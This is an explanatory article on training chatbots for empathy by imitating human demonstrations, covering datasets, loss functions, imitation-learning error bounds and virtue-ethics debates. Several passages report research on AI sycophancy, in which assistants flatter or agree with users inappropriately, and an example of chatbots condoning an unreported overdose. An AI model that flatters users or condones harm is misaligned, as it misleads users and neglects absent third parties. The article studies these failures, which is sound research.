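# Training chatbots to be empathetic and prosocial by imitating human character traits

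## What it means to train a chatbot on a character trait

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most chatbots today run on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Since about 2018, researchers have tried to make chatbots kinder by collecting conversations in which people show a chosen trait, especially empathy, and training the model to reply as those people did.

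*Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018) introduced EmpatheticDialogues, a set of about 25,000 short chats gathered from paid online workers. In one chat, a speaker mentions strange noises around the house at night. The listener replies, "oh no! That's scary! What do you think it is?" The speaker doesn't know, which is what worries them. The listener says they are sorry to hear it and wish they could help work it out.

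A model trained on this chat is given what the speaker has written so far and learns to reproduce the listener's reply word for word. The researchers withheld the emotion label ("afraid") from the model, as they had from the human listener, so it can only recognise fear from the conversation itself. The model is trained to copy the listener's acknowledgement, question and expression of regret. It is also trained to omit practical suggestions, such as checking the back door or ringing a neighbour, because the listener made none. That may be fine between friends, but it may not be in a service that people consult when they are frightened.

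A demonstration is a reply, like the listener's, that a person (or, in later work, another model) writes to show a trait. Trait imitation means training a model to reproduce demonstrations of one named trait.

### Feeling empathy and expressing it

"Empathy" covers at least three things, which Weisz and Cikara distinguish in *Strategic Regulation of Empathy*, a review of the psychological research. Affective empathy means sharing another person's feeling, as when someone else's fear makes you afraid. Cognitive empathy means working out what they think and feel. Compassion, or empathic concern, means wanting them to suffer less or fare better. A parent whose child has fallen out with a friend probably has all three. If the child is crying over a second bowl of ice cream, the parent understands the distress and wants to end it, but hardly shares it.

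The components of empathy predict different behavior. Compassion is the most reliable predictor of helping in the studies that Weisz and Cikara review. Sharing someone's pain predicts helping less reliably, because it can upset people so much that they focus on their own distress or avoid the person who is suffering. The effects of cognitive empathy depend heavily on the setting. In one negotiation experiment, it helped participants create and claim resources, while compassion hindered them. "More empathy" is therefore a vague aim for a chatbot unless its developers specify which component they mean.

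Training data consist of text, so researchers work with expressed empathy, meaning wording that shows understanding of another person's feelings, whatever the writer feels. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020) divides it into emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations. The instructions for peer supporters in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support* (2022) give an example of each: "I feel sorry for you", "This must be terrifying" and "Are you feeling alone right now?" *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) explains that each category is labeled 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong). "Everything will be fine" counts as a weak emotional reaction because it hints at concern without naming it.

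The listener in the chat about noises would score fairly well on this scheme. That listener was a paid worker who had been told to be empathetic and may have felt nothing, but the score would be the same either way. Developers can therefore train a program on expressed empathy without first settling whether it can feel anything.

### Where empathy and prosocial behaviour part

*ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022) defines prosocial behaviour as action that benefits other people or society in general, a definition taken from social psychology. Some psychologists, including Daniel Batson and his co-authors, also require that the action be intended to benefit somebody else, and *The effect of conversation on altruism* uses their definition. Intention is hard to establish in a program, so the definition based on benefit alone is more usable here. It includes discouraging a user from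 harming a third person, even when the user would rather hear something else.

Empathy often leads to prosocial behaviour, but not always. Suppose a man tells a friend that he plans to humiliate his former wife at their daughter's wedding. The friend sees how hurt he is, shares some of that hurt, and says she deserves it. The friend has empathized with the man but made a cruel act more likely. People can also act prosocially without empathy, as when a passer-by calls an ambulance for somebody she finds repellent.

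Kim and colleagues gave three language models the message "I saw someone overdose and didn't tell anyone", and all three condoned it. One of the three was BlenderBot, which Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) had fine-tuned on conversations chosen partly for empathy, as described in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*. Kim and colleagues blame training data that are overwhelmingly positive and agreeable in tone. A single exchange, picked to illustrate a problem, cannot show how common the problem was, and the empathy data may not be the cause, since the fine-tuning covered several skills at once. The exchange does show that including empathy among the training goals was not enough to prevent such a reply.

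### Imitation as next-word training

Training usually has two stages. The model first learns from a great mass of general text (for Rashkin and colleagues, 1.7 billion conversations from the discussion site Reddit). Fine-tuning follows: further training of the same model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, here the empathetic chats. For each human reply the computer calculates a number called the loss, and training consists of making that number smaller. Roller and colleagues give the standard formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

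L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

L is the loss for one reply. The context, x, is the conversation so far. The human listener's reply is y, and yₜ is its t-th token (a word or piece of a word). The model assigns that token the probability p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), given the context and all the earlier tokens of the human reply. Σₜ adds up the logarithms of these probabilities for every token in the reply. Logarithms of probabilities are never above zero, so the minus sign turns the total into a penalty.

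If the model gives the word "scary" a probability of 0.5 after "oh no! That's", the word adds about 0.7 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01, it adds about 4.6. Training then adjusts the model's internal settings slightly to make "scary" more probable in that position, and moves on to the next example. Once the chatbot is in use, it has no human reply to follow, so it adds each word it produces to the context and predicts the next.

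The trait comes in only through the choice of conversations, because nothing in the formula refers to empathy. The same procedure would produce a rude chatbot if it were trained on rude conversations. The formula also doesn't reward kindness itself. "How frightening!" is as kind as "That's scary!", but any probability the model gives to the first leaves less for the second. Over thousands of examples, the model learns what listeners typically write, but it gets no separate instruction about why they write it or when they would stop.

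Retrieval is an older and simpler alternative in which the model picks a reply from a store of sentences people have already written. In the version Rashkin and colleagues used, one part of the model turns the conversation into a list of numbers and another does the same for each stored reply. For each stored reply, the program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, then sends the reply with the highest total. Training raises the total for the reply a person really gave and lowers it for replies taken from other conversations.

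A retrieval chatbot picks its replies from a stored set, so changing that set can change the chatbot's manner without further training. Rashkin and colleagues tested one model on a message from a parent whose son had failed his exams. When it chose from Reddit comments, it replied, "Hopefully his mistakes can help you know what not to do on the tests." When it chose from the empathetic chats, it replied, "Oh no! I'm so sorry! I hope you could pull your grade up!" The second reply is much warmer, but it wrongly assumes that the parent is the student.

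### Preference training and sycophancy

Imitation gives a model one target reply for each conversation. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introductory guide for researchers, notes that this teaches the model how to respond, but not which responses are better. Preference training addresses this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) made one version standard for chatbots. In that version, a model first learns from human demonstrations. People then rank alternative replies, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the chatbot is trained further to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Some later methods train directly on the comparisons, without a second model, and an AI judge can rank the replies instead of people.

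Human judges may prefer a reply because it is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters the user in ways that sacrifice truth or the user's own interests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested, and found that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. More recent work suggests that human judges are less at fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophancy only when it is inappropriate, so comforting someone who has good reason to be upset does not count. In three large sets of human comparisons, the preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one, but only by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often widest where agreement was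 warranted.

The same researchers also trained a small model against an AI judge whose scoring instructions stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one whose judge was told to play those values down. The researchers had picked these values because they expected this effect, and randomly picked values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Still, a judge told to reward empathy can evidently end up partly rewarding agreement.

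### Ratings and outcomes

Researchers mostly test whether a model has acquired the trait by asking people to rate its replies. Rashkin and colleagues showed online workers a model's reply to a conversation it had not trained on and asked whether the reply showed understanding of the speaker's feelings. The workers answered on a scale from 1 ("not at all") through 3 ("somewhat") to 5 ("very much"). They scored relevance and fluency separately, and each model received at least 100 ratings. The human listeners' own replies averaged 4.19 for empathy, so a model that matched them would score about 4.19 rather than 5.

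A single number like this leaves out a lot. Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing*, classified 48 papers on empathy in language technology. Thirty relied on a single label or rating, and 19 of those looked only at emotional empathy. Twenty-eight of the 48 described empathy vaguely or not at all. The rater is also usually someone outside the conversation. Psychologists can test whether an observer has understood someone by comparing the observer's account with that person's own, but Lahnala and colleagues knew of no language-technology research that had done this.

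Asking the person who received the reply would help, but their rating would still not measure an outcome, meaning a change in their condition or conduct, such as sleeping better or getting the lock mended. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. Those who got the sycophantic version rated its replies higher, by 9% according to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), but they were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They reported this willingness straight after the chat, so it doesn't show whether they went on to apologise.

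That result is evidence against flattery more than against a friendly tone. In a companion experiment with imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues varied the style of the reply separately from its content, and a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on participants' willingness to make amends.

### The limit stated in 2020

In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) listed trait imitation among several attempts to make AI systems behave well. They likened it to virtue ethics, the school of moral philosophy that looks to the example of good people. Citing work by Rashkin and by Roller, they wrote that such efforts had been "limited to specific character traits in particular application areas such as chatbots". They argued that none of the approaches they listed dealt with the variety of situations in the open world.

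They made this judgement about a young literature in passing, while introducing their own test, and ran no experiment on empathetic chatbots to support it. The judgement also treats two limits as one, though each needs its own evidence. Researchers may have chosen to train one trait for one use, in which case they can train more traits and try more uses. Or the method itself may be narrow, so that a model that has learned to comfort people is useless or harmful when the conversation moves beyond its demonstrations. The person who hears noises at night may next ask whether a cheap door lock is any good, or announce a plan to wait in the dark with a gun for the neighbour's son. "I'm sorry to hear that" is not an adequate reply to either, and what a model trained on such replies will do remains an open question.

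## Theoretical arguments for and against imitating a virtue

The best philosophical support for trait imitation comes from virtue ethics, to which Hendrycks and colleagues likened the method. Virtue ethicists focus on what a person of good character would do in the circumstances, rather than on which rule applies to an action or what its consequences will be. They generally think that people develop such a character through practice and by learning from others who already have it. If people become kind in this way, training a chatbot on the replies of kind people looks like a reasonable start.

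### The mean and the exemplar

Aristotle placed each virtue between a vice of excess and a vice of lack. Courage lies between foolhardiness and cowardice. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that chatbots should similarly be neither rude nor obsequious. On this view, a chatbot can offer too much sympathy as well as too little, and the right amount depends on the situation. A new widow and a man with a parking fine need different replies. Judging the amount takes practical wisdom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* treats virtue and practical wisdom as central to every form of the theory. Aristotle thought practical wisdom came only from experience of particular cases, so no set of rules could replace it.

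Zagzebski (2010), in *Exemplarist Virtue Theory*, builds the whole of ethics on examples. She defines virtue, duty and the good life by reference to exemplars, people of outstanding goodness whom we identify by admiring them rather than by checking them against a description. In *Virtue Theory and Exemplars*, she compares this to how people could use the word "water" for a "liquid like that" long before anyone knew it was H₂O. Similarly, good people are "persons like that", and we discover which of their qualities are virtues by studying them. This approach is attractive to engineers because they can collect examples of kindness without first defining it.

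*Moral exemplars in theory and practice* (2013) also presents admiration, in her theory, as the emotion that motivates moral learning. A language model in training has no obvious equivalent. The loss described in the previous section counts each demonstrator's words equally, admirable or not, so the developers have to judge who is admirable when they choose the demonstrators. Rashkin and colleagues recruited paid online workers rather than seeking out exceptionally kind people.

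### Two proposals for virtuous machines

Berberich and Diepold argue in *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) that Aristotle's ethics suits machine learning because both rely on experience. They propose inverse reinforcement learning, a less direct kind of imitation than next-word training. A program observes an exemplar and estimates the reward function (a rule for scoring outcomes) that would best explain the exemplar's behaviour. It then trains itself to score highly by that function. If the estimate is good, the program has learned what the exemplar was trying to achieve and could pursue the same aim in a situation the exemplar never met.

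Berberich and Diepold looked for exemplars in Plutarch's biographies and in religious texts, but thought these too few and too remote from modern life. They suggest a modern "Plutarch" instead, which would record how many ordinary people behave in a standard set of situations. The recorded behaviour would be only as good as the people recorded, though Berberich and Diepold expect people to behave better when they know they are on record. EmpatheticDialogues, from the same year, is roughly such a collection for empathy alone.

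Their account of gentleness fits chatbots particularly well. They place gentleness between irascibility and emotional passivity. In their view, a care robot should be gentle and empathetic, but a tutoring program should sometimes scold. They explicitly reject the idea that a moral machine should always be happy and friendly. A chatbot trained only on demonstrations of sympathy would learn at most half of this virtue.

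Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, complains that Berberich and Diepold leave out the technical detail anyone would need to build such a machine. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, supply more of it by translating Zagzebski's theory into formal logic. In slightly simplified form, a learner l acquires a trait from another agent e as follows:

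1. **Value.** Every state of the world has a numerical utility. The value ν of an action is the utility of the states it brings about, minus the utility of the states it ends, added up over each later moment until a fixed cut-off.
2. **Admiration.** The learner admires e's action α if the learner is pleased and believes that e is somebody else, that e really did α, and that ν(α) > 0.
3. **Exemplar.** Once the learner has admired e's actions n times, e is an exemplar for that learner.
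4. **Trait.** A trait is a pair ⟨σ, α⟩, where σ is a type of situation and α a type of action. Agent e has the trait if e has done α in at least m situations and σ is a generalisation that covers them all.
5. **Learning.** If the learner believes that an exemplar has ⟨σ, α⟩, it adopts the rule σ → α, and from then on does α whenever σ holds.

In this system, an agent who tells the truth to Alice, Bob and Charlie has the trait of telling the truth to anyone. A virtue is a trait that at least n virtuous agents share, and an agent is virtuous if at least n others treat it as an exemplar.

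Govindarajulu and colleagues tried the scheme in a small simulated market. A program watched a seller, whom it had already classified as an exemplar, describe a new item as new and an old one as old. When asked about a different item, the program answered truthfully. The rule it had learned was to state what it believed when doing so had positive utility. This is a limited form of honesty, because the rule doesn't cover truths that the program calculates would do more harm than good.

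The learner's moral judgments also depend heavily on the utilities. In Zagzebski's theory, admiration comes before the account of goodness. Here the learner can admire only actions that it already values, and Govindarajulu and colleagues leave open where those values should come from. Stenseke adds that people may disagree about who counts as an exemplar, and reports another philosopher's objection that a machine trained this way will be only as virtuous as the people it copies.

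### Recognising a trait and having it

Hendrycks and colleagues had a more modest aim, which was to test whether models could recognise virtues. They included a virtue task in ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples about morality. Online workers chose two character traits and wrote a short scenario for each, changing as few words as possible between the two. In one pair, Eric sees a man running for the elevator and holds the door with his foot in one scenario but presses the button to close it in the other. Other workers then added traits that did not fit, so that each scenario had five candidate traits, such as polite, rude, mad, shy and fearful. The model had to decide whether the character showed each trait. The task contains almost 40,000 scenario-trait pairs.

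A model scored a point only if it judged all five candidates correctly. Random guessing achieved this 8.2% of the time. ALBERT-xxlarge did best of the models tested in 2020, scoring 64.1% on the ordinary test and 37.8% on a harder one from which the researchers had removed many superficial clues. GPT-3, which was given only a few examples and was not fine-tuned for the task, scored 18.2% and 9.5%. Because all five judgments must be correct, these scores are lower than the models' accuracy on single traits. If ALBERT's errors were independent, its 64.1% would mean about 91% on single traits.

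Even a perfect score would not make a model polite, because the task only asks it to judge Eric. The model never has to act politely itself, for example when answering someone who is being unpleasant to it. Similarly, a confidence trickster is often an excellent judge of who is honest and trusting. Hendrycks and colleagues say they built the dataset to "measure, but not load, ethical knowledge". The ability to recognise politeness is still useful, since developers could use it to filter a chatbot's replies, and a chatbot that cannot tell courtesy from grovelling will struggle to be courteous without grovelling.

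*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) points out that the traditional conception of virtue requires a person to act deliberately and for the right reason, as well as from habit. Neither a recognition test nor a sample of kind replies can establish that a chatbot meets this standard.

### Why copies drift

An imitator learns only from situations that its demonstrators got into. After one mistake it may land in a situation they never faced, where it has nothing to copy and is likely to make another. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors can grow with the square of a task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the bound as:

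J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

π* is the demonstrator's way of acting, and π̂ is the learner's copy of it. J is the expected total cost over a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. The error rate, ε, is the probability that the copy acts differently from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations the demonstrator meets.

Suppose a chatbot writes T = 20 replies in a conversation, with an average error rate of ε = 1%. Its errors can add the equivalent of up to 20² × 0.01 = 4 completely bad replies, compared with 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 if mistakes had no effect on later replies. In the worst case, all the risk falls on the first reply, which then has a 20% chance of error while the rest have none. If that one error ruins the whole conversation, the expected number of bad replies is 0.2 × 20 = 4. Ross and colleagues also cite a milder example, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence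 from the one before. Their formula for that example gives about 1.9 mistakes with the same T and ε.

The bound assumes that it is possible to tell, at each step, whether the copy has departed from the demonstrator. This is easy when the action is turning a steering wheel, but harder in conversation, because two kind people seldom word a reply the same way. If every difference in wording counted as an error, the error rate ε would be close to 1 and the bound would be useless, since the copy's total performance over T steps cannot fall short of the demonstrator's by more than T anyway. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states the bound with that cap, for demonstrators who always act the same way in the same situation. For conversation, the bound makes sense only if "error" means something like a reply that no demonstrator would have given.

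Many mistakes in conversation are also easy to repair. A user can write "no, it was my son who failed", and a decent listener will apologise and carry on. Ross and colleagues show that if the demonstrator could recover from any single mistake with an added loss of at most u, the copy's total added loss is at most uTε. With u = 1, the bound for the 20-reply conversation is back at 0.2. However, ε must now be measured in the situations that the copy itself gets into. Their training method, DAgger, therefore lets the copy act, asks the demonstrator what they would have done in each situation it reached, adds those answers to the training data and repeats. For a chatbot, this would mean paying people to write better replies for conversations in which it has already made mistakes.

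Foster, Block and Misra (2024) give a more fundamental reply in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* Their analysis uses the same logarithmic loss as chatbot training. They assume that the model can represent the demonstrator's behaviour and applies the same learned settings at every step. If the total reward for a task also stays within a fixed range regardless of the task's length, the number of demonstrations needed does not have to grow with length. In small experiments on text generation, length made little difference to performance, though the results were less clear-cut than the theory. But when rewards accumulate at every step and the demonstrator's actions vary unpredictably, as a human writer's do, the number of demonstrations must still grow quadratically with length in the worst case.

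Drift is therefore a weaker objection than the 2010 bound suggests. But all these results compare the copy with the demonstrator on the same task, so they offer no guarantee when a user raises a subject the demonstrators never discussed. That is probably the greater danger for an empathetic chatbot.

### One reply, several rules

A chatbot that never drifted could still have learned the wrong rule. In the chat about noises at night, a listener who reflects the speaker's feelings would reply "oh no! That's scary!", but so would one who agrees with whatever the speaker thinks, or one who writes whatever will please. All three give the same reply because the speaker is frightened, believes there is reason to be, and would like some sympathy. They would reply differently to a man who writes that his colleagues are plotting against him and that he will resign in the morning. The first might say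 "That sounds exhausting", the second might say "They clearly are", and the third would probably praise his courage.

An exemplar's behaviour fits more than one hypothesis about the trait behind it, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. The formal proposal from Govindarajulu and colleagues has this weakness because it defines a generalisation as any set of statements from which the observed cases follow. Honesty towards Jack and Jill follows from both "be honest with everyone" and "be honest with people you know by name". Inverse reinforcement learning does not solve the problem, because a reward function that gives zero to every outcome makes all behaviour equally good, including the exemplar's. Choosing between the candidate explanations therefore requires something besides the behaviour.

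Zagzebski's comparison with water suggests one answer. People could talk about water without knowing its composition because their samples shared a common nature, and perhaps kind replies do too. But sympathetic replies to people who deserve sympathy have several things in common, including agreement, so a chatbot that imitates them might learn to agree rather than to be kind.

The better answer is a practical one. Developers can add demonstrations in which the rules conflict, such as a listener who comforts the man but doubts the plot. The paired scenarios in ETHICS, which differ by a few words and show opposite traits, are a good template. Fine-tuning also starts from a model already trained on a great deal of text about the difference between comfort and flattery, so it may learn the better rule more easily. Human learners also get instruction as well as examples. The philosopher Julia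 Annas, whom Govindarajulu and colleagues cite, describes moral development as starting with unreflective acceptance of instruction and ending with action based on understanding. Character training usually starts from a written description, so it at least gives a model some of the instruction.

### Whether people have stable traits

The case for imitation depends on exemplars having traits to copy, and situationists doubt that they do. Upton defines situationism as the claim that people's actual or perceived situation predicts and explains their behaviour better than their supposed traits do. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used this claim, and the experiments behind it, against virtue ethics.

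In one of those experiments, at Princeton Theological Seminary in 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent students to another building to give a short talk, which for some was about the Good Samaritan. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway. About 63% of those with time to spare offered help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late.

If Harman and Doris are right, a set of empathetic chats may reflect the listeners' situation more than their traits. The listeners were paid, unhurried and instructed to be empathetic. The same people might be curt with a neighbour that evening, and the data would not show it. This would also undermine Govindarajulu and colleagues' reason for wanting virtuous machines, which is that stable and consistent traits would make the machines easier for people to understand and predict.

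Hurka (2020), in *Virtues and vices*, notes that defenders of virtue ethics either dispute the evidence or say that it leaves their philosophical claims untouched. The empirical reply has some force, because behavior on one occasion is a poor test of character, and a trait may show up only in the average of many occasions. The philosophical reply, that virtue can be a sound ideal even if few people attain it, is less useful to a developer who has to hire hundreds of demonstrators.

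Findings about hurried students need not apply to chatbots. Developers don't need demonstrators who are kind in every part of their lives, as long as the chatbot behaves well across the situations it will encounter. Researchers can test this far more thoroughly than they could in a person, by running the same model through thousands of different conversations. Ramanayake and Nallur, however, argue that systems that learn only from behaviour lose the consistency expected of a virtuous agent, and that a neural network trained on care workers' conduct may act inconsistently even in cases it saw during training. Their simulated care robot combines past cases judged by an expert with fixed rules and adjustable character settings.

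### Whether empathy is a good guide

In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom disputes what the previous objections grant, that empathy is worth copying. He criticizes affective empathy, which he compares to a spotlight that picks out one person, often someone nearby or similar to ourselves, and leaves everyone else in the dark. He would rather people acted from compassion guided by reasoning.

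*Immorality From Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson et al., 1995) provides some of the best evidence that empathy can lead people to act unfairly. Participants heard about Sheri Summers, a girl with a terminal illness who was waiting for treatment, and could move her ahead of other children with stronger claims. Those who had tried to imagine her feelings were much more likely to move her up than those who had tried to stay objective. Batson has spent much of his career arguing that empathy produces a genuine wish to help others, but he holds that wanting to help one person can conflict with fairness to the rest.

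Defenders of empathy reply that people can change whom they empathize with. The psychologist Jamil Zaki argues in *The War for Kindness* (2019) that empathy is partly a skill, which people can extend to strangers with practice. Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne, in *Escaping Affect* (2011), found that people felt less compassion for a group of victims than for a single victim only when they expected to be asked for money. Empathy's narrowness may therefore be partly self-protection rather than inherent.

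This defence works better for people than for chatbots. A chatbot usually hears only one side of a quarrel. When a user plans to humiliate a former wife, for example, the chatbot does not hear from her. Training for empathy does little to teach the model to consider an absent person's interests unless some of the demonstrations give weight to them. Experiments are needed to determine whether training for warmth does harm in practice.

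### Whether empathy needs feelings

A separate dispute concerns whether a program can offer empathy. Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather argue in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (2022) that it cannot offer the kind that matters in medicine. They hold that a good clinician's understanding depends on an emotional response to the patient, and that a program may identify a patient's emotion but feels nothing in response. Anat Perry argues in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023) that empathy from another person shows they have chosen to spend limited time and emotional effort on you. A program cannot show this, because it sympathises with every user and gives up nothing to do so.

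Michael Inzlicht and colleagues take the other side in *In praise of empathic AI* (2024). They focus less on whether a program truly empathises than on whether people benefit from its replies. Human listeners get tired, avoid painful conversations and favour their own group, whereas a chatbot can give the thousandth user as much attention as the first. They acknowledge risks, including that people may come to prefer chatbots to each other. Bloom is a co-author, which need not contradict his objection to letting shared feelings guide action, because a program can express empathy without sharing feelings.

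Part of this disagreement is about what "empathy" means. Montemayor and Perry defend felt empathy, while Inzlicht and colleagues defend expressed empathy. But the sceptics' arguments also have testable consequences. If a clinician's feelings help reveal what a patient is really worried about, a chatbot should be worse than a good doctor at noticing what a frightened patient has left unsaid, however warm its wording. And if Perry is right that empathy is valued partly for what it demands of the person giving it, a comforting message should lose some of its value when the recipient learns that a program wrote it.

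## What the demonstrations contain

The trait enters training only through the demonstrations, so it matters who wrote them, what instructions the writers had, and which situations the demonstrations don't cover.

### Short chats between paid strangers

To write EmpatheticDialogues, Rashkin and colleagues recruited 810 workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers did the job in pairs:

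1. Each worker chose an emotion word, such as "proud" or "terrified", and described in one to three sentences a situation in which they had felt that way.
2. One of them, the speaker, started a chat about the situation they had described.
3. The other, the listener, replied with instructions to be empathetic, seeing neither the emotion word nor the description.
4. After four to eight messages, the pair swapped roles and talked about the other worker's situation.

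The researchers took their 32 emotion words from several earlier datasets. After the first few rounds of collection, new workers could choose only from the three emotions used least so far, and returning workers only from those they had used least themselves. Each emotion therefore has a roughly equal share of the chats. This gives a model practice with rare feelings, as the researchers intended, but the proportions are artificial, since people who write to a support service are probably afraid more often than they are proud.

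The finished dataset has 24,850 conversations averaging 4.31 messages each, so a typical listener wrote about two replies. A model trained on them has thousands of examples of how to open a conversation but very few of how to respond by the tenth reply.

A minority of the workers also did most of the writing. The median worker took part in 8 conversations but the average was 61, so the less active half filled at most 7% of the speaking and listening roles. Rashkin and colleagues limited their busiest workers to 100 conversations each, but only after collecting about 10,000 conversations. They also read random samples of those workers' chats to check quality.

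In the ten randomly chosen chats in the paper's appendix, one speaker dreads ringing the landlord about late rent, another has taught a puppy to sit, and a third has won $100 on a scratch card. Some replies barely count as empathy, such as the "nice" and then "really?" given to a speaker who loves enchiladas. None of the ten speakers is planning anything that a friend would try to stop, though one listener does question a speaker's theory that a bat seen in daylight has rabies, before agreeing that it would be alarming either way.

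### What the listeners do

Welivita and Pu (2020), in *A Taxonomy of Empathetic Response Intents in Human Social Conversations*, studied the listeners more systematically. They took 20 conversations for each of eight basic emotions, and an expert labelled the purpose of every sentence the listeners wrote, 521 in all. The labels fell into 15 types. Questions made up 24.4% of the sentences. Acknowledgements, such as "That sounds like double good news", made up 22.5%. Agreement came third, at 9.6%.

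Suggestions and advice together made up only 6.7%. Disapproval accounted for 1.15%, or six sentences. In the paper's example, a listener insists that America is doing well, which is disagreeing about the state of the country rather than objecting to something the speaker plans to do.

Agreement was about eight times as common as disapproval. The data therefore rarely show whether a listener agrees with the speaker or only understands them, which is a concrete case of the underdetermination described in the previous section. The large share of acknowledgements helps a little because, as Welivita and Pu point out, a listener can acknowledge a feeling without endorsing the speaker's choices.

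Six sentences from 160 conversations are a small basis for any estimate. Welivita and Pu used an automatic classifier to label the whole dataset and found similar proportions. However, the classifier covered only the eight most common types and counted disapproval as "neutral", so its results cannot confirm how rare disapproval is. It was also only 66% accurate on a test with 41 possible labels.

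The classifier's results show that listeners typically begin with questions and acknowledgements, then move towards agreement and suggestions as the chat goes on. They also become more emotional. In one chat, a speaker describes a rotten cheeseburger, and the listener first asks about it, then says they never want to eat at McDonald's again. Welivita and Pu suspect that such listeners have begun to confuse the speaker's feelings with their own, but say that longer conversations are needed to confirm this.

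### Empathy among other skills

In *Can You Put it All Together*, Smith, Williamson and colleagues (2020) collected BlendedSkillTalk because few people want to talk to somebody who is only sympathetic. They had 2,679 workers hold longer chats, averaging 11.2 messages, and asked them to be knowledgeable, be empathetic or talk about themselves as the conversation required. Each worker had two sentences of invented biography to work from, such as "I design video games for a living."

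One worker in each pair also saw three suggested replies on each turn. The suggestions came from three models, one trained on personal small talk, one on facts from Wikipedia and one on EmpatheticDialogues. The worker could use, edit or ignore them. Workers used a suggestion in 20.5% of their messages, and 40% of the suggestions they used came from the EmpatheticDialogues model. Some of the human demonstrations therefore contain sentences that a model wrote and a person corrected.

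Other workers then labelled the messages in more than 700 of the conversations. Of the 7,380 labels, 20.3% were "empathy" and 43.7% were "personal background". A message could have several labels, so these are not shares of messages. The labellers were generous with the "empathy" label. In the paper's sample conversation, the only message given that label is "Sounds nice. Are they new or vintage?", about a pair of glasses. A reply about playing games after a hard day at work, adapted from the empathy model's suggestion, was labelled "personal background".

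BlendedSkillTalk includes conversations in which people move between sympathizing and chatting about topics such as football. EmpatheticDialogues was not designed to capture this. BlendedSkillTalk is less useful for teaching a chatbot to handle conflict, because Smith and colleagues removed every conversation containing a message that a safety classifier had flagged. A chatbot trained on the remaining conversations therefore has few examples of how to answer an abusive user.

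### Supporters who passed an exam

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, argued that people are not naturally good at supporting others and that demonstrators should be trained first. They wrote a tutorial based on the psychologist Clara Hill's theory of helping skills, with a quiz for each skill. Of 5,449 applicants, 425 passed. The resulting dataset, ESConv, contains these supporters' conversations with 532 help-seekers, who were also paid workers. Most of the problems they discussed were current and real, such as continuing depression, a job crisis, a break-up, trouble with friends or pressure at school.

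Before each message, the supporter picked one of eight strategies and then wrote something to fit it. The shares of the strategies give a fair picture of what a model has to copy:

| Strategy | Share of supporters' messages |
|---|---|
| Question | 20.9% |
| Affirmation and reassurance | 16.1% |
| Suggestion | 15.6% |
| Self-disclosure | 9.4% |
| Reflection of feelings | 7.8% |
| Information | 6.1% |
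| Restatement | 5.9% |
| Other (greetings, thanks and so on) | 18.1% |

These conversations contain far more practical help than those in EmpatheticDialogues and are much longer, averaging 29.8 messages. However, self-disclosure is awkward for a chatbot to copy, because a supporter who writes "I feel the same way!" may be telling the truth, while a chatbot that has learned to write it is making up a personal experience.

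The help-seekers rated the intensity of their distress from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 4.04 before the conversation to 2.14 after it. Liu and colleagues take this as proof that the support worked, but part of the improvement comes from selection, because they normally accepted a conversation only if the help-seeker's rating had fallen by at least a point. Choosing conversations that seem to have helped is a sensible way to pick demonstrations, but it makes the ratings poor evidence of how often the supporters helped.

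Hill's theory has three stages: exploration, insight and action. Liu and colleagues replaced insight with comforting, because reinterpreting somebody's feelings is risky for an inexperienced supporter. They also dropped the skill of "challenging", which means pointing out contradictions or irrational beliefs that a person has not noticed or does not want to give up. This was prudent with crowdworkers, but it also means the supporters had no training in how to respond to, for example, a man who is sure that his colleagues are plotting against him.

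### Grading the replies of untrained peers

Unlike *ESConv*'s supporters, who worked from a tutorial, users of support forums write to each other without training, pay or a researcher's instructions. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* collected 10,143 pairs of posts and replies from TalkLife, a peer-support network, and from mental-health forums on Reddit. Eight annotators, trained by phone, used a scheme called EPITOME to grade each reply from 0 to 2 on each of the three kinds of expressed empathy introduced earlier.

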